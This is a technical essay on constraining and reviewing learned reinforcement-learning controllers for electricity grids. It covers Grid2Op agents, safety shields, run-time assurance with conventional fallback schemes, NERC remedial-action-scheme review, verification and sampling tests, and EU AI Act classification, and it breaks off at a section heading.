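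Suppose lines A and B bring 60 and 80 MW into a substation, and lines C and D carry 90 and 50 MW out. Line C has a limit of 75 MW, so it is overloaded. If the agent puts A and C on one bar and B and D on the other, C can carry only what A delivers. If the incoming flows stayed the same, C would carry 60 MW and D 80 MW. In practice the incoming flows would shift too, which is why agents simulate an action before choosing it. Reconnecting a substation costs almost nothing, whereas changing generators' output means compensating their owners.

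*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) sets out the rules for each run, or episode. A line that exceeds 150% of its rating trips at once and stays out for at least 50 minutes. The agent has 10 minutes to fix a smaller overload. The episode ends in failure if any customer or generator loses its connection, part of the grid becomes an island, or the power flow equations have no solution. Otherwise it lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

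The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so the agent's job is close to that of an operator or a slow RAS dealing with overheating lines. Grid2Op produces one state every five minutes and cannot represent the swings that threaten Jim Bridger within a fraction of a second, so success in it is no evidence about faster schemes.

### Short action lists

The number of possible layouts grows very quickly with the size of a substation. One substation in a 36-substation competition grid has 17 connections: 12 lines, four generators and one load. Each can go on either busbar, which gives 2¹⁷ combinations. Swapping the two bars changes nothing, so only half of these, 65,536, are different. Another 31 would leave generators or the load on a bar with no line:

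2¹⁶ − (2⁵ − 1) = 65,505

The whole grid has nearly 70,000 such actions, so this one substation accounts for most of them. Chauhan and colleagues ran extensive simulations to find the actions with the most effect and gave their agent, PowRL, only 240. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how another team chose 208 actions. Whenever the simulated grid was in trouble, a program tried every action and added the best one to its list.

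This is the agent's action set, and engineers could review its 240 entries one by one, much as they review the actions of a RAS. For instance, they could check that every breaker involved can be operated remotely, or remove any layout that leaves a city dependent on one line. But each row of a RAS table also gives the conditions for its action. PowRL's list omits these conditions, so the neural network selects when to use each layout, and a layout that is harmless at night may overload a line in the evening. The list is also specific to one grid, so someone has to repeat the simulations after a new line or substation enters service.

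*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an agent that uses a new shortlist of actions each time the grid is in danger. A second neural network predicts how heavily the busiest line would be loaded after each of 66,978 actions, and the agent chooses among the 512 with the best predictions. This avoids using one list for all conditions, but it makes the shortlist much harder to review than a fixed one, because any of the 66,978 actions could appear on it over time and a trained network decides which ones do.

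### Staying idle until a line nears its limit

Nearly all Grid2Op agents have an activation threshold, which serves the same purpose as arming in an automatic scheme. PowRL first simulates one step in which it does nothing. If the most heavily loaded line would stay below the threshold, the agent leaves the grid alone or restores the original layout. The neural network chooses an action only if the line would exceed the threshold.

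Van der Sar and colleagues found that published agents used thresholds for acting that ranged from 60% to 100% of a line's limit, averaging about 93%. They then tested several values on a grid with 14 substations. An agent trained and run with a threshold of 80% survived 45% of the time steps on average, while one with a threshold of 99% survived 97%. They explain that interfering with a healthy grid tends to make it less stable. They expect thresholds above 100% to do worse, because lines would start to trip before the agent acted.

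Here a limit improved the agent's performance, but the result depends on how the simulator defines danger. A line at 90% of its limit is below the threshold, but losing a neighbouring line might push it to 130%. Real operators have to meet the N-1 test. Grid2Op's basic rules do not require this, although some versions include an opponent that disconnects lines. The arming level of a RAS is based on studies of the next failure, which a threshold on present loading does not account for. On a real grid, an agent that waited for 99% would often be leaving the grid in a state that operators are required to correct.

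### Small steps and a way back

By default, Grid2Op lets an agent change one substation and switch one line per step. The agent must then wait before changing the same substation or line again. With five-minute steps, an agent can reconfigure at most 12 substations in an hour. Like the ramp limit on AGC, this gives operators time to notice a controller that is behaving strangely.

The cap of one substation is weaker than AGC's cap of 4 MW per cycle because it limits the number of commands but not the effect of each one. A single action at the 17-connection substation can reroute power on a dozen lines. A limit on authority would also have to cap the resulting change in flow, which requires a simulation.

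Many agents return the grid to its reference layout, with everything at each substation on one busbar, once the danger has passed. They do this when the loading of the busiest line is below a second threshold, which ranges from 80% to 95% across the published agents. One agent also waits a minimum time between such moves to avoid switching back and forth, and another makes them only between 3 and 6 a.m., when the grid tends to be calmer. The rule keeps the grid near a layout that engineers know well and stops the effects of many small changes from accumulating.

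In the 14-substation tests, adding this rule raised survival from 87% to as much as 94%. But when van der Sar and colleagues trained an agent with the rule and then ran it without, survival dropped to between 59% and 73%, well below an agent that had never had the rule, because the policy had come to depend on it. Switching off even a rule that seems minor on a learned controller therefore calls for new tests, whereas an operator can usually predict the effect of switching off one limit on a conventional scheme from the remaining logic.

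### The shield

These limits restrict which actions an agent can take, and when, but they don't check whether a particular action is safe at that moment. A shield does this with a separate program that engineers write by hand. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield copies the present state of the grid into a simulator, applies the action and calculates the line loadings one step later.
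3. If every line stays within a set limit, the shield passes the action on.
4. If any line would exceed the limit, the shield blocks the action and substitutes a fallback.

The shield's closest counterpart in a RAS is supervision, but the shield requires a second calculation to agree rather than a second measurement. It applies the same test regardless of how the policy arrived at its proposal.

In the April 2026 preprint *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik tested such a shield in Grid2Op, with a loading limit of 98% and doing nothing as the fallback. Malik compared a flat agent, in which one network chooses actions directly, with a hierarchical one, in which a network picks a goal from a short list and a second layer carries it out. Malik trained the agents only on the 14-substation grid.

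| Grid and conditions | Agent | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Flat, no shield | 164 | 92% | None |
| 14 substations, normal | Flat, shield | 188 | 89% | Not given |
| 14 substations, line outage | Flat, no shield | 50 | 121% | None |
| 14 substations, line outage | Flat, shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
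| 14 substations, line outage | Hierarchical, shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 88% | None |
| Large grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 98% | None |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The best evidence for the shield is the outage test, where it more than tripled the flat agent's survival. It contributed little to the hierarchical agent's perfect record in that test, since it blocked an action only once in four episodes. On the large grid, the shield also seems to have lowered the hierarchical agent's peak loading from 98% to 87%. But that test was too easy to show whether a shield prevents blackouts, because even the flat agent without a shield survived every step, with almost the same peak loading as the full system.

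The samples are also small. Malik ran 30 episodes in normal conditions and 20 with an outage. An agent that failed in 14% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of surviving 20 in a row. The preprint gives no number for the large grid, but its default is five episodes. An agent that failed in 45% of episodes would survive all five about 5% of the time. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, compared with the usual 28 days.

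The preprint also describes the design inconsistently. In the main text, the shield looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one, but in the appendix it simply does nothing. The main text lists several kinds of action, while the appendix limits the agents to disconnecting single lines or doing nothing. The text also still contains an instruction to replace the figures with images from a draft. The results are a reason to test shields further, but they can't support Malik's broader claim that this architecture offers a practical path to deployment.

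### Why doing nothing is a poor fallback

Malik's shielded flat agent reached an average peak loading of 114% in the outage test, although the shield was supposed to enforce a 98% limit. A shield can prevent an action from causing an overload, but it can't remove one that an outage has already caused, so the overload remains if the fallback is to do nothing.

The rule can even leave the grid more overloaded than it would be without the shield. Suppose an outage pushes a line to 130% of its limit and the agent proposes an action that would bring it down to 105%. Because 105% is above the 98% threshold, the shield blocks the action and the line stays at 130%. A better rule would also accept an action if it left the grid less overloaded than doing nothing would. The shield would then need two simulations for each proposal, and engineers would have to decide how to compare one bad overload with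 several mild ones.

Tests show that inaction alone offers little protection. On their 14-substation grid, van der Sar and colleagues found that an agent that never acted survived 20.9% of the time steps, or about six days out of 28, and completed no episodes. Demand and renewable output keep changing, and eventually a line overloads and trips. When an opponent was also disconnecting lines, the same agent survived 1.9% of the steps, or about 13 hours. On a 36-substation competition grid, Chauhan and colleagues reported a survival rate of about 24% for doing nothing.

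The 1.9% figure partly reflects how severe the attacks were. A program that tried every listed action in simulation before each move survived only 9% of the steps under attack. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. Without attacks, the same program survived every step, so inaction was the problem in those tests.

In the 14-substation survey tests, an agent that did nothing lasted almost 1,700 steps on average, more than eight times the length of Malik's episodes. Malik's comparisons don't include a do-nothing agent. The set-ups may differ, but such an agent might well have beaten Malik's unshielded agent, which averaged 164 steps in normal conditions.

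A simpler controller would be a more useful fallback. One candidate is the program that simulates every listed action and takes the one that leaves the busiest line least loaded, because engineers can read its logic. With 133 actions, it needed about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the neural network, but either is fast enough when the grid allows minutes to act. On a larger grid, it would need a short list of actions. One team came second in a 2021 competition using this method with a list of 208 actions.

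If one reconnection could not relieve the overload, the winning agent in that competition tried a sequence of them, then changed generators' output, and finally disconnected a line. Agents could also raise an alarm to call for an operator, and earned more points for naming the right part of the grid. A limited attention budget discouraged constant alarms. A person can serve as a fallback here because there are several minutes to respond, but a fast RAS has to act too quickly for that.

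### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

When a controller sets a continuous quantity, such as a generator's output, a shield can replace an unsafe command with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits, rather than block it. Mathematicians call this projection onto the safe set.

With a single number, projection is simply a cap. If AGC may move its plants by 4 MW in one cycle and a policy asks for 7, the plants get 4. With several numbers the limits can interact. Suppose two plants feed a line with room for another 100 MW, and a policy asks for increases of 80 and 60 MW. The shield looks for the increases x and y that minimise

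(x − 80)² + (y − 60)², subject to x + y ≤ 100

Projection takes 20 MW off each plant's increase, so the plants raise their output by 60 and 40 MW. The grid gets 100 MW of the 140 MW commanded, whereas it would have received none if the command had been blocked.

Projection works only if at least one safe command exists. If the line is already overloaded by 150 MW and the plants can lower their output by only 100 MW in time, no command satisfies the limit. The designer has to specify in advance what happens in that case, for example that the plants reduce the overload as far as they can and alert the operator.

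### Building stability into the policy

Checking each command separately doesn't prevent oscillation, and neither do the range and ramp limits on AGC. For some tasks, a designer can rule out oscillation by restricting the form of the policy before training begins.

Voltage control offers a simple case. Suppose a device measures the voltage error e, in kilovolts above the target, and absorbs an additional amount of reactive power g(e) at each step. Every megavar it absorbs lowers the voltage by X kilovolts. If nothing else changes, the next error is:

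e_next = e − X × g(e)

The error shrinks at every step if X × g(e) has the same sign as e and is less than twice its size. With X at 0.1 kV per megavar and an error of 4 kV, absorbing any amount between 0 and 80 megavars shrinks the error. Absorbing 30 leaves an error of 1 kV, and absorbing 60 overshoots to −2 kV, which is still smaller in size. Absorbing 90 overshoots to −5 kV, and if the controller continues this way, each swing will be larger than the last.

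The designer can therefore let a neural network produce only a number s between 0.05 and 0.95, and set

g(e) = 2 × s × e / X

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

e_next = (1 − 2s) × e

Whatever the network has learned, 1 − 2s lies between −0.9 and 0.9, so the error shrinks by at least 10% at every step. Training can still change how fast the controller responds, but it cannot make the response unstable. Control engineers call a quantity that must keep shrinking a Lyapunov function. They use the same idea for frequency and for networks with many devices, where the mathematics is harder.

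This is a stronger guarantee than a shield's because it covers all future steps, but it depends on X. If a line outage doubles the effect of each megavar, the factor becomes 1 − 4s. At s = 0.95 that is −2.8, and the voltage swings grow rapidly. The designer therefore has to use the largest X for any layout the grid might be in, which makes the controller slower when X is smaller. The guarantee also assumes that the device can deliver the output the formula gives, so it no longer holds once the equipment reaches its limit.

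### What a shield depends on

A shield's forecast depends on how accurate its model of the grid is. In Grid2Op, the shield can use the same simulator that determines what happens, so its model is almost perfect. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need fast and reliable approximations. The model there may have the wrong rating for a line or treat a line under repair as in service.

The model also has to calculate the right quantities. A shield that checked only line loadings would have missed the effect on voltage of reconnecting 400 kV lines before the Iberian blackout. It would probably have approved the reconnection, because extra lines spread the power over more routes.

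A wrong measurement can cause errors in both the policy and the shield. Suppose a reading sticks at 70% while the line's real loading climbs to 98%. The agent proposes an action that adds 10 percentage points, the shield predicts 80% and allows it, and the real loading rises to 108%. If the activation threshold uses the same reading, it fails too. Separate meters for the shield would help. So would comparing each reading with the state estimator's value, a check European operators adopted for AGC after the frozen readings of 2019.

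Finally, the shield has to check far enough ahead. Suppose an action leaves the busiest line at 96%, and rising demand adds one percentage point every five minutes. The action passes a one-step check with a limit of 98%, but the line exceeds 100% within half an hour. By then the substation may still be in its waiting period, which would prevent the agent from undoing the change. Malik names checks over several steps as future work, particularly for overloads that develop slowly.

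Looking further ahead takes little computation if the shield simulates the agent doing nothing after the proposed action. Six steps then take six simulations, though the shield will reject some actions that a later move would have made safe. Allowing for later moves takes far more computation, because with 240 possible actions at each step, three steps have 240³, or almost 14 million, possible sequences. Either way, the shield needs a forecast of demand and of wind and solar output, which adds another source of error.

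The shield could also apply the N-1 test by simulating the loss of each line after the proposed action. The 36-substation competition grid has 59 lines, so this would take up to 59 more simulations per proposal. The test would bring the shield closer to the standard planners apply to a RAS, but the shield would also reject more actions. On a heavily loaded grid it might reject all of them, and the outcome would then depend entirely on the fallback.

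## What a reviewer could check in a learned controller

So far, the limits on Grid2Op agents have only had to satisfy the researchers who designed them. On a real grid, an independent reviewer would have to decide whether the limits were tight enough. In North America, the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, does this for a RAS. NERC chose reliability coordinators as the reviewers because they know about problems in neighbouring areas and are less likely than the owner to have a stake in any one scheme.

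### What the reviewer receives and decides

The owner must send the coordinator the scheme's conditions, actions and detection logic, along with diagrams, a dated summary of the studies behind the design, an evaluation of how the scheme interacts with others, and a description of how to test it. The coordinator then has four full calendar months to review the scheme, unless they agree on a different schedule. NERC recommends a review panel with experts in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on, and the coordinator makes the final decision.

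The coordinator also decides whether the scheme has "limited impact", meaning that it can't contribute to a wider collapse by acting wrongly or by failing to act. One of NERC's examples is a scheme that trips generation or load to relieve an overloaded line. The owner has to show that the grid can withstand losing that generation or load when nothing is wrong. If the scheme fails to act, the overload must do no harm outside a contained area.

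An older western class, which NERC accepted as a starting point, included a scheme only if its failure to operate could not cause the loss of 300 MW of load or 1,000 MW of generation. Limited impact schemes are exempt from the single-failure tests, but according to FERC, NERC explained that they must still meet every performance requirement in the planning standard.

A panel can do all this in four months because a conventional scheme takes only one action in each situation. Suppose a scheme covers 20 contingencies and has five arming bands. Its table has 100 rows, each with one action. If a detailed simulation takes ten minutes, one computer can check every row in about 17 hours. Even with extra runs for stuck breakers and failed relays, the simulations will take far less time than the panel's discussion of the results. Planners can repeat the checks at the five-year evaluation.

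NERC's checklist for reviewers includes checking whether the logic matches the right actions to the right conditions. In a neural network, that match is spread over thousands or millions of trained numbers, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from reading them.

Within 120 days of a scheme operating or failing to operate, its owner has to help determine whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had side effects. For a scheme that follows a table, "as designed" means that it took the action the table lists for those conditions. A neural network's output always follows from its trained weights, so an investigator could call its response wrong only by comparing it with something written outside the network, such as a list of permitted actions.

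### Testing every permitted action

The reviewer can instead test the controller's possible actions without examining how it chooses among them. NERC gives the coordinator the final say on which parts of a scheme count as components. If the coordinator counted the trained policy as a component, the single-failure tests would apply to it, and the grid would have to withstand its malfunction. Because nobody can list all the ways a neural network might go wrong, the reviewer would assume that the policy could take any permitted action at the worst possible moment, or do nothing, and would test each possibility.

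Take a controller with 240 permitted actions, as many as PowRL had, each of which changes the layout of one substation. Including the reference layout, it can put the grid into 241 layouts with a single action. For each layout, the reviewer simulates the intact grid and the 20 contingencies, at five levels of flow:

241 × 21 × 5 = 25,305 simulations

At ten minutes each, the runs take 176 days on one computer but about 18 days on ten, which is well within the four months. If the controller deals only with slow overloads, a steady-state calculation may be enough. Each one takes ten milliseconds, so all the runs would take about four minutes.

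Some combinations will fail, as when a layout that is safe at low flow might overload a line in the highest flow band. The engineers can remove that layout from the list or, better, forbid it only in the conditions where it failed. They end up with a table of permitted actions for each condition, and a small program outside the neural network enforces it. Unlike a RAS table, which has one action in each row, this table leaves the policy a choice among several. The reviewer can approve it without knowing which action the policy will choose.

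The five flow levels are a weak point. Planners designing a RAS row usually know which conditions are hardest for it, such as a summer peak, and can concentrate on those. With 240 actions, the hardest conditions may differ for each one, and for some they may be a windy night with little demand. Repeating the test for day and night in four seasons would raise the total to about 202,000 simulations and would still leave out many combinations of wind, sunshine and maintenance.

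For a controller that raises and lowers the output of power plants, the reviewer can check the range limits instead of a list of actions. The reviewer can't test every possible combination of outputs, but testing the extremes is usually enough. If line flows change in proportion to the plants' output, which is roughly true for small changes, the highest flow on any line occurs when each plant is at the top or bottom of its range. Five plants have 2⁵, or 32, such combinations. This test covers the plants' final outputs, but a controller could still cause trouble by oscillating before the plants reach them.

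### Several actions in a row

The test becomes much harder if a combination of actions can cause harm. There are almost 14 million possible sequences of three actions for one condition, and simulating them all at ten minutes each would take one computer 263 years.

Many of those sequences lead to the same layout. Splitting substation A and then B gives the same result as splitting B and then A, and a steady-state calculation depends only on the final layout. The reviewer can therefore count layouts instead of sequences. If the actions all affect different parts of the grid, the number of layouts with exactly three changes is:

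(240 × 239 × 238) / 6 = 2,275,280

The intermediate layouts have one or two changes, so testing every layout with up to three changes covers every order in which the controller might make the changes. If some actions affect the same substation, there are fewer layouts to test.

| Changes from the reference layout allowed at once | Layouts | Simulations for 105 conditions | One computer, 10 milliseconds each | One computer, 10 minutes each |
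|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 25,305 | 4 minutes | 176 days |
| 2 | 28,921 | 3.0 million | 8.4 hours | 58 years |
| 3 | 2,304,201 | 242 million | 28 days | 4,600 years |

The number of changes in place at once therefore matters more to the reviewer than the rate at which the controller makes them. A controller limited to one action an hour can still make 24 changes in a day and reach a layout that nobody has studied. If it may have only two substations away from the reference layout at once, it has to restore one before changing a third. Returning to a reference layout thus also keeps the controller among the layouts the reviewer has tested.

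The program that enforces the rule should count changes using the measured positions of the breakers. Suppose the controller commands a substation back to its reference layout, but a breaker sticks. A program that counted commands would treat the substation as restored and allow another change, leaving the grid with one more change than the reviewer had tested.

### A controller that is harmless when silent

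Suppose a learned controller replaces the RAS on the invented path, and a separate program limits it to tripping at most four of the eight 250 MW units. The grid can withstand a false trip of that size, so a reviewer can accept the controller's false trips without knowing anything about its neural network.

A cap on the learned controller's actions can't help if the generators fall out of step because the controller failed to act. The owner could make such a failure harmless by keeping the flow at or below 1,400 MW, but the controller would then be unnecessary.

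The central difficulty in approving a learned controller by its limits alone is that limits don't show whether it will act when needed. A reviewer can approve the controller without examining its internals if it does no harm either by acting wrongly or by failing to act, but then the grid can't be relying on it to prevent a collapse. The more the grid depends on the controller to act, the more the reviewer needs to know about whether it will.

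A controller can be useful without being essential. Suppose operators pay a gas plant in the city to produce an extra 100 MW so that less power has to cross a weak line. A learned controller might find a network layout that relieves the line for free. If the controller stops working, the operators go back to paying the gas plant, and the only loss is money. This works only if the plant can raise its output before the line overheats. If the plant's owner closed it because the controller had worked well for years, the controller would become essential without anyone having reviewed that change.

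The limited impact class allows somewhat more than this. Under NERC's definition, the grid may depend on such a scheme to prevent a local overload, provided the trouble can't spread. The planning standard still applies, so the owner would need to show that the line stays within its limits after the contingencies that standard covers. If the owner can't show that without the learned controller, they would again have to prove that the controller will act.

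### A conventional scheme behind the learned one

The main answer is for the grid to rely on something other than the learned controller. Control engineers call this approach run-time assurance. One such design, Simplex, has three parts: a learned controller that normally makes the decisions, a simple controller that engineers can fully review, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when necessary. Unlike a shield, which checks individual commands, the monitor can take the learned controller out of service altogether.

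The conventional controller has to meet the reliability requirement on its own. The reviewer can then approve that controller like any other remedial action scheme (RAS), and needs to establish only that the learned controller can't put the grid in a state the conventional one can't recover from. The learned controller still benefits the grid whenever it does better than the conventional one.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch. In this invented example, a line must never carry more than 600 MW. The learned controller can raise the flow by up to 30 MW a minute, and changing demand can add another 10. The monitor checks the flow once a minute, and the conventional scheme needs another minute before the plants respond to it. In those two minutes, the flow could rise by 80 MW, so the monitor has to switch at 520 MW. If the loss of a neighbouring line could also add 100 MW at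 once, it has to switch at 420:

**switching level = limit − fastest rise × delay − largest sudden jump**

600 − 40 × 2 − 100 = 420 MW

Once the conventional scheme takes over, it must also be able to lower the flow faster than demand raises it. If demand adds 10 MW a minute and the scheme can remove only 5 MW a minute, the flow keeps rising, and no switching level can guarantee that it stays below 600 MW.

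As with arming, different thresholds for switching to the conventional controller and back would prevent repeated switching when the flow hovers around the switching level. A more cautious designer would leave the conventional controller in control until an operator had found out why the monitor switched.

A fast scheme leaves no time to switch to a conventional controller after a learned one has acted. The Jim Bridger RAS already uses about 61 of the 83 milliseconds available. A conventional controller that waited to check whether the learned controller's trip had worked would start after 61 milliseconds at the earliest. It would need another 45 for its own processing and the generator's breaker, so it would finish at 106 milliseconds, when the generators might already have fallen out of step.

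The learned controller could still help before the event. On the invented path, it might choose which four of the eight units to arm, perhaps the cheapest to restart, from 70 possible combinations. A few lines of ordinary code can check that it has chosen four running units at full output, and use a default list otherwise. The conventional scheme then trips the units. This gives up most of what makes a learned controller attractive, but a reviewer could approve it almost immediately.

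The two controllers can also interfere with each other. If the learned controller trips four units on the invented path and the conventional one, without accounting for this, trips the other four, the grid loses 2,000 MW. The conventional scheme would need to subtract what the learned controller had already tripped, as the Jim Bridger scheme does when a second line fails. If the learned controller has changed the layout of a substation, the studies behind the conventional scheme may no longer apply. The 25,305 simulations should therefore include the conventional scheme, to show that it works in every permitted layout.

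The monitor can also fail. Like a shield, it needs its own measurements, and the reviewer has to apply the single-failure tests to it. This is still much easier than reviewing the network, because the monitor's rule fits on one line.

### Proving what a network will do

If no conventional scheme can meet the requirement, the reviewer needs evidence about the policy itself. The strongest evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the policy behaves correctly for every input in a range.

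A very small network shows how this works. Its only input is the path's flow F, and its output T is the number of megawatts to trip. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = F − 1,400, or zero if that is negative

h₂ = F − 1,900, or zero if that is negative

T = 1.3 × h₁ − 0.6 × h₂

The reviewer wants proof that T is at least 600 MW at every flow from 1,900 to 2,000 MW. Testing a thousand flows would leave gaps between them, so the verifier works with ranges:

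1. Over this band, h₁ lies between 500 and 600, and h₂ between 0 and 100.
2. The lowest possible T combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂: 1.3 × 500 − 0.6 × 100 = 590. This is 10 MW short, but the network may still be correct, because h₁ is smallest at 1,900 MW and h₂ is largest at 2,000, so the two never occur together.
3. The verifier splits the band at 1,950 MW and repeats the calculation. The lower half gives at least 620 MW and the upper half at least 655, so the property holds everywhere in the band.

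With one input, two pieces were enough. If a network had 30 inputs and the verifier had to split each range in half, it would have to check 2³⁰ pieces, which is more than a billion. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds and choose their splits carefully, but exact verification of networks built from neurons like these is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in computing time in the worst case.

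Besides size, another obstacle is that the proof above covers only the network's output, not whether tripping 600 MW keeps the generators in step. To prove that, the verifier would also need the nonlinear equations that describe how the grid changes over time. Otherwise, engineers have to use simulations to find the required action, as they do for a RAS, and then prove that the network always takes it.

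If engineers can write down the required action, they can usually enforce it directly. A line of code that raises T to 600 MW whenever the neural network sets it lower gives the same guarantee without a proof, and it still works after the network is retrained. Verification is more useful for showing how the network behaves inside the limits. For example, a proof that its choice doesn't change when each reading is wrong by up to 2% would show that small meter errors can't make it switch back and forth. Such a proof would be useful, but it would fall far short of proving that the grid is safe.

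### Testing by sampling

Sampling is simpler and works for a network of any size. The reviewer draws conditions at random, simulates the grid with the controller, and counts the failures. If it handles 3,000 events without a mistake, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 is unlikely, because a controller with that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a run:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.05

At ten minutes per event, one computer can run the whole test in three weeks. A real scheme that operates once in five years would take 15,000 years to encounter as many events.

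The result applies only to the kinds of conditions the reviewer sampled. If the controller always fails in a situation that comes up on average once in 10,000 sampled cases, 3,000 tests have about a 74% chance of missing it. Missing it is more dangerous if the situation matters more than its frequency suggests, and large blackouts tend to begin in such situations. A second program can search for conditions that make the controller fail, which is much more efficient than random sampling, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

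A simulator can also leave out the cause of the next failure. Before the Iberian blackout, some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than required. A simulation that used the official settings would have kept those plants connected, so even millions of successful tests would not have revealed the problem. Wrong models affect conventional schemes too, but engineers can at least read a RAS row and ask which assumptions it depends on.

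Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A controller with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes the test 5% of the time. If a developer submits 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Reviewers would therefore need to know about every failed attempt, and the tests should use cases that the developer hasn't seen.

### Turning the policy into a table

Engineers could also use the network to write a table, then install only the table in the controller. For the scheme with 20 contingencies and five bands, they would run the network on each of the 100 combinations and record the resulting action. The reviewer could then simulate all 100 rows exactly as for a RAS, even though machine learning suggested the actions.

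This works because the table has only two inputs. A policy that uses ten measurements, each divided into five bands, would need 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, rows. A decision tree is more compact because it divides the conditions only where the policy's choice changes. It leads to an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a line is above 90% of its limit. If no series is longer than ten questions, the tree has at most 1,024 endings, which a panel could plausibly check. But even a readable format can grow too large, as the Jim Bridger scheme's tables of coefficients have.

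The tree usually won't copy the network's policy perfectly, so it matters which one controls the grid. If the tree does, the reviewer has checked the actual controller, and any difference from the network affects only performance. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, every difference is a decision that nobody has reviewed. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so with 98% agreement, about six a day would differ from the tree's. These might well occur in unusual conditions, where the tree had few examples to learn from.

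### Why three copies do not help

An owner might propose running the policy on three computers with a two-of-three vote. This protects against a broken computer but not against the network's own mistakes, because three copies of one network make the same mistakes when given the same measurements.

Giving each copy its own meters would protect against a bad reading but not against a bad policy. Three networks trained separately would disagree more often, but if they learned from one simulator, they could all share its mistakes. Pairing the learned controller with a conventional scheme that engineers designed from separate studies would provide more independence. If the coordinator counts the policy as a component, three copies won't pass the single-failure tests unless the owner can show that they don't fail together.

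### Would a trained policy count as a RAS?

A reviewer would first have to decide whether PRC-012-2 applies at all, because it covers schemes that respond to "predetermined" conditions. Even a network that has stopped learning may detect danger to the grid using criteria it learned in training, rather than conditions an engineer identified in advance. Its owner would then have trouble completing the paperwork, which asks for the contingencies or conditions the scheme was designed to handle.

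The simplest solution is to keep the trigger outside the learned policy. Engineers write a rule in advance for when the controller may act, such as "line 1 is out and the flow is above 1,400 MW", and the policy only chooses the action. The definition doesn't require a fixed action for each condition, so the table of permitted actions could serve as the description of what the scheme does. NERC has not ruled on such a design, and a coordinator could reasonably ask for more.

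If a coordinator decided that a learned controller wasn't a RAS, the controller would be exempt from this review, though the other reliability standards would still apply. That would be strange, because the controller is harder to understand than the schemes the standard covers.

A network's trained numbers determine which action follows which condition, so they serve as the controller's logic. Retraining therefore differs from changing a scheme's numerical settings, which an owner may do without a new review. In NERC's example, an owner may replace an old relay with a modern one that performs the same functions, but using the new relay to add logic requires a review. By that standard, a retrained policy needs one too. If the coordinator approved only the trigger, the permitted actions and the conventional scheme, and assumed the worst about the policy, retraining would change nothing that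 the coordinator had relied on. The owner could then argue for a much shorter review.

### What authorities have said so far

The clearest official advice is to keep people and conventional equipment in place. It comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with partners that include agencies in six other countries. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in equipment that controls physical processes, such as those in power plants and water systems. *Principles* advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. It also recommends a way to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, which is close to the Simplex design.

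NERC's 2024 white paper on AI gives operators the final input on AI-generated actions. This can work for an overheating line, where a person has several minutes to decide. But a person can't respond in time when a scheme has to act within 83 milliseconds, so this approach would keep AI out of the decision once a fault has begun. An operator could still approve a list of permitted actions beforehand, but would not be approving each action as it came up.

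In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues distinguish uses of AI by the harm they could do. They suggest that autonomous protection may need a hybrid design with a fallback and manual operation, whereas reports on customers' energy use can be more fully automated. They also report that there is no widespread regulation of AI in the electric sector, and they expect adoption to outpace standards. PRC-012-2's checklists, which date from 2016, contain nothing specific to machine learning.

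The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of use.

The definition of a safety component is less settled. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft requires the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost. The company using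 the system must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples classify as high-risk a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures. They do not classify a tool that forecasts demand to optimise the grid as high-risk, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. A tool that forecasts imbalances under human supervision is also not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability.

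None of the electricity examples is a controller that acts on the grid by itself. The closest comparison is a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights, which the Commission classifies as high-risk. By that reasoning, a learned RAS that prevented damage to lines or generators would probably be high-risk too. There would be a good argument for excluding a controller that only reduced costs and had a conventional scheme behind it. The draft's distinction is thus close to the one a RAS reviewer would make between controllers the grid relies on for protection and those it can do without.

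The transition rules give owners a reason to deploy controllers early. According to McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators treated retraining as a significant change, a company would lose the exemption by retraining its controller. The company might then keep running the old version even after the grid had gained new lines and power plants.

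## What the bounds cost in performance

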